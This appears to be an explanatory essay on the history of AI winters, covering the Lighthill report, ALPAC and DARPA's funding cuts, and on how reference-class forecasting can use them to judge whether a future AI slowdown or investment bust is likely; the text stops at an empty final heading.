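# AI winters as evidence about a future slowdown or investment bust in AI

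## What an AI winter is and how past cases can inform a forecast

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two. In the mid-1970s government agencies in Britain and the United States cut their support for leading AI laboratories. In the late 1980s a commercial boom in expert systems collapsed, and much public funding was lost too. Expert systems are programs that apply the rules of human specialists to a narrow task. The present boom rests on deep learning, which trains neural networks. These are models with many layers of simple units that learn by adjusting the numerical weights on their connections. Deep learning has attracted far more investment than expert systems did, and people who expect the boom to end often cite the winters as precedent. The value of that precedent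 depends on what happened in each winter and how much anyone can infer from so few cases.

### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" came into use around 1984. That year, during the expert-systems boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a session called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its meeting in Austin, Texas. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript under the same title.

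Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, opened the session by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a new programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency and the largest early funder of AI, collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not drive. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project makes no progress, every start-up fails, and big firms such as Texas Instruments lose interest. A backlash follows, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott thought even a milder version of this scenario unlikely. He remarked that "some" already called it the "AI Winter", so the term is older than the panel, though the transcript gives no author for it. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that the name was a play on nuclear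 winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

Popular retellings wrongly credit the warning to Roger Schank, also of Yale, together with either Marvin Minsky or John McDermott. Minsky was not on the panel, and his name comes up only because another panellist had met him at a seminar earlier that week. Nobody in the transcript describes the chain reaction that appears in these retellings, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then cut their budgets, and serious research stops. Schank in fact dismissed the press as "completely and utterly irrelevant".

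Schank was worried about big business. Firms such as Xerox, Exxon and Hewlett-Packard had set up AI groups, and many of the people in them had done little more than read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, Schank predicted, company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the DARPA officials who ran the research budget. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed the best-known commercial expert system, doubted that disappointment would have this effect. People might be wrong about what AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how often projects succeed or how often a finished system makes mistakes, but he expected them to come away better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a shake-out among equipment makers and expert-system firms, with government funding steady or rising.

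At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the apocalypse was taking place just as Drew McDermott had described it. This is a slight overstatement, since Haigh also reports that DARPA's work on speech recognition progressed well in the same years.

### When the winters began and ended

The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993. Haigh found both date ranges on Wikipedia when writing *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a Communications of the ACM column in which he disputes the first. Few people disagree about when the second winter began, but other accounts put its end at 2000 or later.

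The disagreement comes mostly from people measuring different things. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, looks at which techniques and applications researchers worked on, and dates the end of the winter to the mid-1990s, when methods that learn from data began to emerge from the laboratories. Attendance at AI conferences gives a much later date. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, attendance peaked in 1986, hit bottom around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Printed mentions of artificial intelligence were still falling in 2010, when they were less than a third of their peak. No Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to AI work from 1995 to 2010. Haigh relies on evidence of this kind in calling the episode a two-decade slump.

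Some of these measures exaggerate the winter. Researchers who worked on neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s generally called their field machine learning, partly because the winter had given "artificial intelligence" a bad name, so counting uses of "artificial intelligence" misses their work. The dates are also largely based on the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Even so, the estimates vary widely. Counting from 1987, the second winter lasted six years, thirteen years, or about 25 years, depending on what counts as its end. Estimating how long a winter typically lasts therefore requires first defining when one ends.

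### Scaling plateaus and investment busts

In conversation, people often use "AI winter" for two different problems, a scaling plateau and an investment bust. Developers have improved deep-learning models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable weights inside a model). A scaling plateau is a period in which further scaling yields little new capability, even if money is available. An investment bust is a large, lasting fall in spending on AI, whatever the state of the technology. A drop in share prices alone is not a bust, because a company can keep building data centres while its shares fall.

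Either can happen without the other. Take an imaginary company that has just trained a model with ten times the computing power of its last one:

| | Spending holds up | Investment bust |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling works | *Neither.* The new model does jobs that the old one could not, and the company orders more data centres. | *Bust alone.* The new model is much better, but sales do not cover the company's debts. Lenders pull out and the company cancels its next data centre. |
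| Scaling plateau | *Plateau alone.* The new model is barely better. Customers still pay well for what it can do, so the company keeps building to serve them. | *Both.* The new model is barely better, customers see no reason to pay more, and investors refuse to fund a larger one. |

Scaling costs money, so an investment bust can slow AI progress, and a plateau in progress can frighten investors. But these effects may be weak or slow, and evidence for a slowdown is weak evidence for a bust, or the reverse.

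Writers who compare AI booms do not always distinguish a technical slowdown from an investment bust. Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding runs out; Senator puts expert systems here. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world. In all three, investment follows the technology's performance. Senator has no separate category for a technology that keeps improving while its investors lose heavily. The closest example is the internet, which Senator places under "explosion" while noting its growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s.

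Some people in the 1980s also believed in scaling. At the Austin panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the idea that more of the same, such as 30,000 rules on a faster machine, would be enough. Users of expert systems then ran into limits that were partly technical ones of this kind. The programs were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge and could not learn, and more rules cost more to maintain. An AI winter is by definition a fall in funding and interest, so only the history of each case can show whether the technology had stalled.

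### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to help forecast it, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred among them. The method of forecasting from them comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduces it to three steps: choosing a class of similar past cases, finding the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new case within that distribution, allowing for its particular features. Kahneman called this the outside view. The inside view, which comes more naturally, is to study the project itself and imagine how it will unfold.

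Kahneman's own example is a team of academics and teachers in Israel who were writing a school curriculum. The members wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curricula to recall similar teams at the same stage. About 40 per cent of them had given up, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years to finish. The expert thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the result. The expert had known about the earlier teams from the start, but had gone along with the short estimates until a colleague asked how similar teams had done.

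The final adjustment can take a simple mathematical form, which pulls the forecaster's own guess towards the average of the class:

forecast = class average + *r* × (own guess − class average)

The value *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such guesses have matched outcomes in the past. For the curriculum, we can use 8.5 years, the middle of the seven-to-ten-year range, as the average for teams that finished, and 2 years as the team's own guess. If guesses of this kind are poor, with *r* at 0.2, the forecast is 8.5 − 0.2 × (8.5 − 2), or 7.2 years. That forecast assumes the team finishes, and there is a separate 40 per cent chance that it never will. A forecaster with a good record has a higher *r*, so their forecast can differ more from the class average.

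An audience member in Austin recalled that DARPA had cut its speech-understanding research in the 1970s, and asked why things should go differently this time. Ohlander took the inside view, putting the chances of a repeat at "nil" and citing the enthusiasm of the agency's director. A mathematician in the audience took the outside view, saying that mathematics had gone from a shortage of PhDs in the early 1960s to a glut by the end of the decade, and that other technical fields had been through similar cycles. To the mathematician, AI looked like a boom with a potential bust ahead. That forecast was more accurate than Ohlander's, but one good forecast is little evidence that the outside view is more reliable.

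Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from building projects, where past cases are plentiful. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project (2019)*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects. AI has had only two winters, or one if Haigh is right about the 1970s. Changing the verdict on one of two cases moves the base rate by 50 percentage points, compared with 4 points if there are 25 cases. Adding other technologies would enlarge the class, but each addition would loosen the comparison, and Flyvbjerg requires a class to be narrow enough for real comparison as well as broad enough for statistics. He also concedes that a class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

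The other main danger is choosing a reference class to suit the conclusion. The choice "involves both art and science", according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), and the need for judgment leaves room for wishful thinking. Chandrasekaran told the Austin audience that machine translation, which had lost its American funding in the 1960s, was the wrong comparison for AI because it had rested on too few ideas. He preferred biotechnology, whose companies had survived a period of incredible claims, and so expected no more than an "AI dusk". His reasons were respectable, but his conclusion was also what a nervous field wanted to hear. A questioner mentioned two other technologies that would each give a different forecast: airships, which never became a major business, and telephones, which took decades to become one.

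Counting only winters is a subtler version of the same mistake. A list of winters contains only booms that ended badly, so estimating how often booms end badly requires counting the successes too. Haigh gives the example of relational databases, from the same years as expert systems. They also began as bold ideas of disputed practicality and reached the market through start-ups with university ties, and they became standard in business. The winters can still help with the narrower question of how deep and long a bust might be if one came.

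With so few cases, the details of each matter more than the count. Four of them bear directly on a forecast:

- Cause: why the money went, and in particular whether the technology had stalled or the funders had changed their minds for other reasons.
- Depth: how much funding disappeared, and whether the whole field lost it or only a few prominent laboratories and firms.
- Duration: how long the money stayed away, by a stated measure.
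- Continuing work: which research went on without it. Neural-network research, from which deep learning grew, continued through the second winter, largely outside the elite AI laboratories.

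## Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973

The British part of the first AI winter centres on the Science Research Council (SRC), the main source of money for university science, and a survey of AI by Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid dynamics. The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, commissioned the survey, though some accounts wrongly say that Parliament did.

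The SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most AI groups in the United States used. Flowers wanted an opinion from outside the field and commissioned Lighthill to write one. Histories usually date the commission to 1972, but *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) cites a letter from Flowers to Lighthill of September 1971. Lighthill charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day and finished in July 1972. He presented his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The SRC published it with four replies early in 1973, in the volume by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues now known as the *Lighthill Report*.

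### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose:

| Category | What it covers | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical | Respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped |
| B: the bridge, or "building robots" | Programs and machines that mimic human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing useful work | Deeply discouraging |
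| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Models of the brain and of psychological processes, for comparison with experiments | Respectable progress, mostly of benefit to psychology |

Lighthill's argument depends mostly on his categories. Automation has more in common with control engineering than with brain research, and brain research has more in common with biology and psychology than with automation. According to Lighthill, only the bridge could unite them in a single field called AI, and the case for funding it was that its results would help the other two. He thought those results had helped very little. If he was right, there was no field of AI to support, only some engineering and some biology that used computers.

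Lighthill also criticised work in categories A and C. He considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and machine translation a notorious disappointment. But he expected A and C, unlike B, to advance if researchers worked closely with industry or with experimental scientists.

The published survey contains no costed recommendations, and Lighthill removed his comments on particular British projects. That leaves a forecast for the next 25 years, in which the bridge would keep failing, losing first prestige and then funding, and AI would split in two. Lighthill acknowledged that his readers could do a great deal to make this forecast come true, at least in Britain.

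### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed the disappointments on one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs of the time solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are a million possible sequences of 6 steps and a trillion of 12.

A computer that checks a million sequences a second finishes the 6-step problem in one second but needs more than eleven days for the 12-step problem. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. Lighthill was in effect predicting a scaling plateau for programs of this kind, because the combinatorial explosion would quickly cancel the benefit of more computing power.

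The usual way to limit this growth is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising choices. If a heuristic cuts the choices at each step from 10 to 3, there are only 531,441 sequences of 12 steps, fewer than the 1,000,000 sequences of 6 steps without it. Lighthill objected that good heuristics came from people. The modest strength of chess programs came from formulas that humans had devised for judging a position. DENDRAL, a program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory data, worked well because its builders had put so much detailed chemistry into it. General-purpose problem-solving programs had always done badly.

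The best counterexample was a program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it enough to add a postscript about it. But he pointed out that a large computer could barely hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider range of subjects.

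### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to find the general mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not engineers or biologists had a use for them. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, made the same objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that the methods needed to solve a problem depend more on the problem than on who or what is solving it. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors", so researchers can study looking ahead as a subject in itself.

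This was the critics' best point, and Lighthill's own postscript supports it. He counted Winograd's program as a robot, which puts it in category B, but credited it with changing how psychologists thought about language, which belongs to category C. On that evidence, work in category B had contributed to category C at least once.

The dispute over the combinatorial explosion was less one-sided. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and that heuristics existed to reduce it. His answer rebuts the charge that the field had failed to notice the problem, but leaves open whether the field could solve it. McCarthy also conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and that inventors of general schemes had published predictions that proved wrong.

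Lighthill and McCarthy were both wrong about chess. Lighthill found it discouraging that after 25 years programs played only like a good club amateur. McCarthy bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and lost. He also thought master-level play would need programs that recognised general patterns in a position. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it relied mainly on very fast search and a scoring formula built by people, which is close to how Lighthill had described chess programs.

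Lighthill reported a general view among students of the subject that no highly general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He declined to speculate beyond 2000, and general-purpose language models have since done what he thought remote. Some of his narrower judgments failed sooner. He called reading handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but it was in commercial use in the 1990s.

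Donald Michie, who had founded Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, had the most to lose. His reply defended the department's work and asked for more money for computers. He complained, then and for years afterwards, that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty and had consulted too few experts, especially abroad. The haste is hard to deny. The complaint about experts is weaker, because Lighthill named about fifty people whose work or comments he had used, including McCarthy, Minsky and Winograd. Agar discovered that Michie himself, in a 1964 survey of British computing for the SRC, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his three categories from this drawing, directly or indirectly.

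The quarrel became public in 1973, when the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Michie's department three years earlier. Nils Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers that May. British researchers were less united. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, as did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a leading scientist in Michie's own department. Longuet-Higgins believed that AI was worth doing mainly for what it could reveal about the mind, and he coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply.

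### The trouble at Edinburgh

Longuet-Higgins's reply was part of a longer dispute. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), by an archivist at the Royal Society, describes growing friction in the department after Gregory left in 1970. Gregory had handled much of the administration, which nobody was keen to take over, and the research groups were competing for computer time. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out.

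This background has led historians to ask whether the survey was really about AI in general. Agar found that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report appeared independent. Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that the SRC commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill's later account makes this plausible. In a 1982 letter he blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and wrote that his report had helped AI there to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But Lighthill was writing ten years after the event and had a reputation to defend, so the letter is better evidence of what he thought the report had achieved than of what Flowers intended.

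Agar attributes the report's conclusions mainly to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed an important paper on aerodynamic noise by sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Someone with that outlook was likely to approve of automation and dislike robots that stacked toy blocks, regardless of what the SRC hoped to hear.

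The British funding cut had at least three causes: search methods had reached a real limit, members of a department were in conflict with each other, and the reviewer distrusted research without an application. Only the first is a technical stall, so a forecaster who counts Britain simply as a case of AI losing its funding because it failed leaves out the other two.

### How much Britain lost

Popular accounts often say that the report led to the complete dismantling of British AI research. Bushell makes the milder claim that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. Neither claim comes with figures for grants before and after 1973. The overview published with the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade, but also says that AI research continued.

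Williams (2024) calls the years after the report a lean time for AI in Britain and says Edinburgh's AI department had four academic staff in 1979. That is tiny for what had been one of the country's two main centres, but measuring the cut would require a comparable count from before 1973. The figure also leaves out Michie, who by then worked in a separate unit. Britain therefore provides no reliable percentage for the depth of an AI winter.

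The fate of the institutions is clearer, and they do not appear to have been dismantled. In 1974 Edinburgh reorganised its AI work into a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed by the logician Bernard Meltzer, and set up the Machine Intelligence Research Unit for Michie. The new department created one of the world's first undergraduate courses in AI and turned the material into a textbook. Bundy (1983), a member of the department, reports in *Edinburgh AI Dept* that its undergraduate and postgraduate teaching had grown steadily since 1974. Teaching gave the department a reason to exist that did not depend on research grants. Also in 1974, as Alonso records, the British society for AI researchers separated from the British Computer Society, where it had been a study group, and became an independent learned society.

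Research that had another patron, or could claim to be psychology or linguistics, was easier to protect than an ambitious robot project that needed SRC money and an American computer. Sussex gained from Edinburgh's troubles. Longuet-Higgins moved there in 1974 and worked on computer vision, producing algorithms that, according to Bushell, laid the groundwork for much of today's image recognition. He held a Royal Society professorship until he retired in 1988, so his post did not depend on the SRC's opinion of AI. Gregory had already secured Medical Research Council support for a laboratory in Bristol. At Essex, Yorick Wilks worked on language processing by computer in the second half of the 1970s.

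None of this shows how British AI would have done without Lighthill. In *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, and Martin Lam, who defended Lighthill, were still arguing in 1990 about why the field had achieved so little. Sparck Jones pointed to its small size, noting that Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. Lam replied that molecular biology had attracted people because it had delivered results. He rejected the idea that the "Lighthill winter" had held AI back, but admitted that nobody could test whether AI would have thrived without the report. The low student numbers are consistent with both explanations, since a field can be small because funders gave it too little money or because it gave students little reason to join.

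### The recovery

The money began to return after 1982. In September of that year the council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", its name for expert systems and related work. It accepted the findings, which became part of the Alvey programme, the government's answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In October Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years before, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the council and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Edinburgh created a chair of artificial intelligence in 1985 and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *About Jim Howe*, appointed Howe, a founding member of Michie's old department.

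The British winter lasted a little over nine years, measured from the report's publication to the review meeting. Nobody had solved the combinatorial explosion in that time, but funders had turned to expert systems, which avoided the worst of it by keeping to narrow subjects, and they were afraid of falling behind Japan. DENDRAL, which Lighthill had singled out for praise, was an early expert system. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He was arguably right about the kind of program that attracted the money, but the field had not split as he predicted, and the new money went to work that was still called AI.

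## American funding cuts from 1966 to 1976

Accounts of the first AI winter in the United States usually treat three separate losses of funding as one. After a critical report in 1966, government agencies stopped paying for most research on machine translation. From 1969 Congress restricted military research funding to work with a military use, which changed the terms on which DARPA supported the leading AI laboratories. In 1976 DARPA declined to renew a large speech-understanding programme. Each loss had its own causes, and machine translation began losing funding well before 1974, the usual starting date of the winter.

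### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The boom in machine translation began with a demonstration at IBM's headquarters in New York on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University organised the event with IBM. Plumb (1954) wrote in a front-page New York Times article, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

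The system had only six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, many of them stems and endings rather than whole words. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the program chose between meanings. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the program check the code on the next entry, the word's ending. The program chose "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule translated the ending *-a* as "of" and moved it to the front, producing "of angle".

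Reports at the time said that the machine translated more than 60 sentences. Popular accounts give the number as 49, which is how many Paul Garvin, the linguist on the project, later published. The builders had made the dictionary and rules specifically for the sentences it translated. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert still forecast that computers might be translating in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years".

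The main sponsors of machine translation research were the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In April 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, which published its findings in November 1966 as *Language and Machines*.

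ALPAC concluded that the agencies had supported machine translation mainly for practical reasons, so it assessed whether the work was worth buying. Nobody had yet used a computer to turn general scientific writing in a foreign language into useful English without human editing, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. In tests on physics papers, readers of raw machine output scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than readers of human translations, and read 21 per cent more slowly. Even after an editor had corrected the output, comprehension was 13 per cent lower.

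Editing also raised the cost of machine translation. An Air Force unit that edited machine output spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while human translators on contract charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either. About 500 were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee wrote that it might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need for machine translation, but it found none.

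ALPAC printed recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology, followed by sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read. One of the newer programs had translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls the comparison a major flaw, because the newer programs were handling text that nobody had prepared for them and some were still experimental. This is a fair objection to using the samples to measure progress, but the comparison does explain why the demonstration had misled people. A program's success on a few dozen chosen sentences may tell us little about how the same method will do on ordinary text.

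ALPAC still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, and to fund practical ways of making human translation faster and cheaper. Other members of the academy feared that agencies would read the criticism and cut all research on language by computer, so Pierce added an estimate that computational linguistics deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres.

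### How much machine translation lost

The $20 million that popular accounts often give as the loss is what the government had already spent over about ten years. ALPAC's total was $19.8 million, but Hutchins thinks spending on American research was nearer $12 million to $13 million, because ALPAC's total includes foreign and unrelated projects and a good deal of computer equipment. These totals average $1.2 million to $2 million a year over ten years. A complete withdrawal would have cost the field roughly that much annually, which is less than Pierce proposed to spend on computational linguistics.

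The military part of the spending had also fallen before the report came out. These are ALPAC's figures for the Department of Defense, in thousands of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Air Force | Navy | Army | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 50 | 225 | 1,202 |
| 1962 | 561 | 75 | 110 | 746 |
| 1963 | 600 | 130 | 175 | 905 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 150 | 230 | 2,425 |
| 1965 | 680 | 150 | 175 | 1,005 |

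Total funding more than halved between 1964 and 1965. Some of that fall may reflect an unusual year in 1964, and the agencies may have been holding back money while the committee deliberated. But projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received nothing since 1963. Sponsors were already losing patience before the report gave them a reason not to resume funding.

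According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and for years afterwards researchers were almost ashamed to be interested in the subject. A few projects survived. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and the Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical, but he criticises the committee for considering only American agencies reading Russian and overlooking businesses that needed other languages.

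Of the American funding cuts, the one to machine translation had the most to do with technical failure. The failure was only part of the reason, though, because the agencies could buy better translations from people at about the same price.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the end of open-ended grants

DARPA paid for AI research through its Information Processing Techniques Office, which opened in 1962 under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. The office gave long-term support to a few groups that its managers knew well. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the laboratories did not formally compete for the money or have to promise any particular product. MIT's Project MAC, which mainly worked on letting many people share one computer, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

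The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, dates the change to 1969. That year Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office and made AI a formal programme with its own budget line. Managers now had to justify the programme to the Department of Defense and Congress, and they asked the laboratories for more reports and more tangible results.

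Congress added legal pressure in November with the Mansfield Amendment, a response to many Americans' dislike of the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War. The amendment, section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred the Department of Defense from using money authorised by the act for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It applied to all military research and did not mention AI.

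The restriction covered only the money in that year's act. In the act for the following fiscal year, Congress required only a "potential relationship" to a military function for research that contractors chose themselves and charged to the government. The restriction seems to have affected DARPA for longer than its wording required. According to the National Research Council, Roberts and later heads of the office had to defend AI research as immediately useful to the military, and members of Congress questioned work on chess and draughts.

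Haigh gives a later date, writing that in 1973 Congress explicitly prohibited the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose. The National Research Council mentions only the 1969 amendment, so Haigh may mean a further law or may have misdated the first one. The date matters for explaining the cuts because a 1969 restriction came more than three years before the Lighthill report and cannot have been a reaction to it.

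Lighthill had some influence in America, though people disagree about how much. After his report, the Department of Defense set up the American Study Group, a panel that included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts. Its conclusions informed George Heilmeier, a defence official who later became director of DARPA. In 1982, James Fleck linked the two reviews to DARPA's decision to move money from robotics towards "mission-oriented" work. The shift hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a mobile robot called Shakey. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, said the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country".

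After open-ended grants ended, DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the National Research Council. But researchers there lost much of their freedom to choose problems without thinking about applications.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, gave a harsher account than the National Research Council. He told Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. Moravec thought the researchers had brought this on themselves by promising too much, delivering less, and then feeling unable to promise less in their next proposal. Both accounts could be true if DARPA cut a few projects sharply and kept the laboratories' overall support fairly steady. But Moravec reported a threat, and his account includes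 no record of the contracts before and after it.

### The Speech Understanding Research programme

DARPA began its largest known AI project of the decade, the Speech Understanding Research programme, after the restrictions took effect. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Pierce. According to Roberts, Pierce thought it impossible for a computer to understand human speech.

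Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. An advisory group that included Licklider and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The speech was to be continuous, which is much harder to recognise than separate words because speakers don't pause between words. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

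Five main groups took part. Carnegie Mellon built two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). SRI and the System Development Corporation developed a fourth together, but nobody tested it.

Carnegie Mellon's two systems worked quite differently. Hearsay-II divided its knowledge of speech among separate modules, which posted their guesses in a shared database called a blackboard, where other modules could use or correct them. Harpy had the utterances it might hear largely built in, and looked for the one that best fitted the sound. The National Research Council judges that Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, which implies that Hearsay-II and HWIM did less well. (It lists the second Carnegie Mellon system at the demonstrations as Hearsay-I, but other accounts of the tests name Hearsay-II.)

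The result was open to dispute because nobody had settled the details of testing at the start. The target specified a vocabulary of 1,000 words but not how freely speakers could combine them. If any word can follow any other, there are a million possible word pairs, but if the rules of the task allow only 30 words after each one, there are 30,000, and the system has far fewer chances to make a mistake. Harpy depended on such restrictions. Its builders believed it had met the target, but a manager who had imagined a pilot giving spoken orders in natural English could reasonably feel disappointed. Some of DARPA's research managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

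### Cancelled in 1974 or completed in 1976

The evidence is against the claim in some popular histories that DARPA felt cheated by Carnegie Mellon and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. That sum was the annual budget of the whole speech programme, which Carnegie Mellon shared with the other groups. The National Research Council places the demonstrations five years after the programme began in 1971, and says Carnegie Mellon's speech work under the programme lasted until 1975, after the supposed cancellation.

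Licklider's recollection is also consistent with the programme having been completed. He had advised on its targets and served a second term as head of the DARPA office. In 1988 he said that the project had met its main objectives "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced an impressive device to show people. His verdict deserves some caution because he had helped to write the targets, but he had less reason to misremember whether the programme had produced results. It ran to the end of its term in 1976, and DARPA cancelled the planned continuation.

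Assuming the second phase would have cost as much as the first, the decision cut funding by $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years. DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984, though companies such as IBM kept working on it in the meantime. This time, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to test the systems.

The best system arguably did what the sponsor had asked but lost its funding because the target was too far from anything the sponsor could use, so forecasters should be careful about treating this as a case of technical failure. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, drew a different lesson in 1985, citing the programme as an example of the danger of setting short-term goals for an immature field. Both readings may be right, since a team can meet an early milestone without getting close to a product.

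### DARPA's AI budget in the 1970s

The best evidence for the depth of a winter would be DARPA's spending on AI in each year of the decade. The National Research Council's annual tables start only in 1984, so for the 1970s there are just a few separate figures:

- In the 1960s, a third of Project MAC's budget gave AI at MIT about $770,000 a year.
- From 1971, the speech programme had $3 million a year for five years, divided among several institutions.
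- In 1984, DARPA spent $21.6 million on basic AI research, before counting applied work.

These figures cannot show whether the total fell in the middle of the decade. The speech programme brought in new money when it began, and may have made up for losses elsewhere until 1976. Any fall was over by 1984, when the figure was high, but a new boom was under way by then.

The National Research Council's claim that support for the three main universities hardly diminished may not account for inflation, since it does not specify whether the dollars are adjusted. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1970 and 1976, so a grant that stayed the same in dollars would have lost about a third of its value. If the claim refers to unadjusted dollars, the laboratories' real funding could have fallen noticeably without any official cutting their budgets.

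### Haigh's case against a first AI winter

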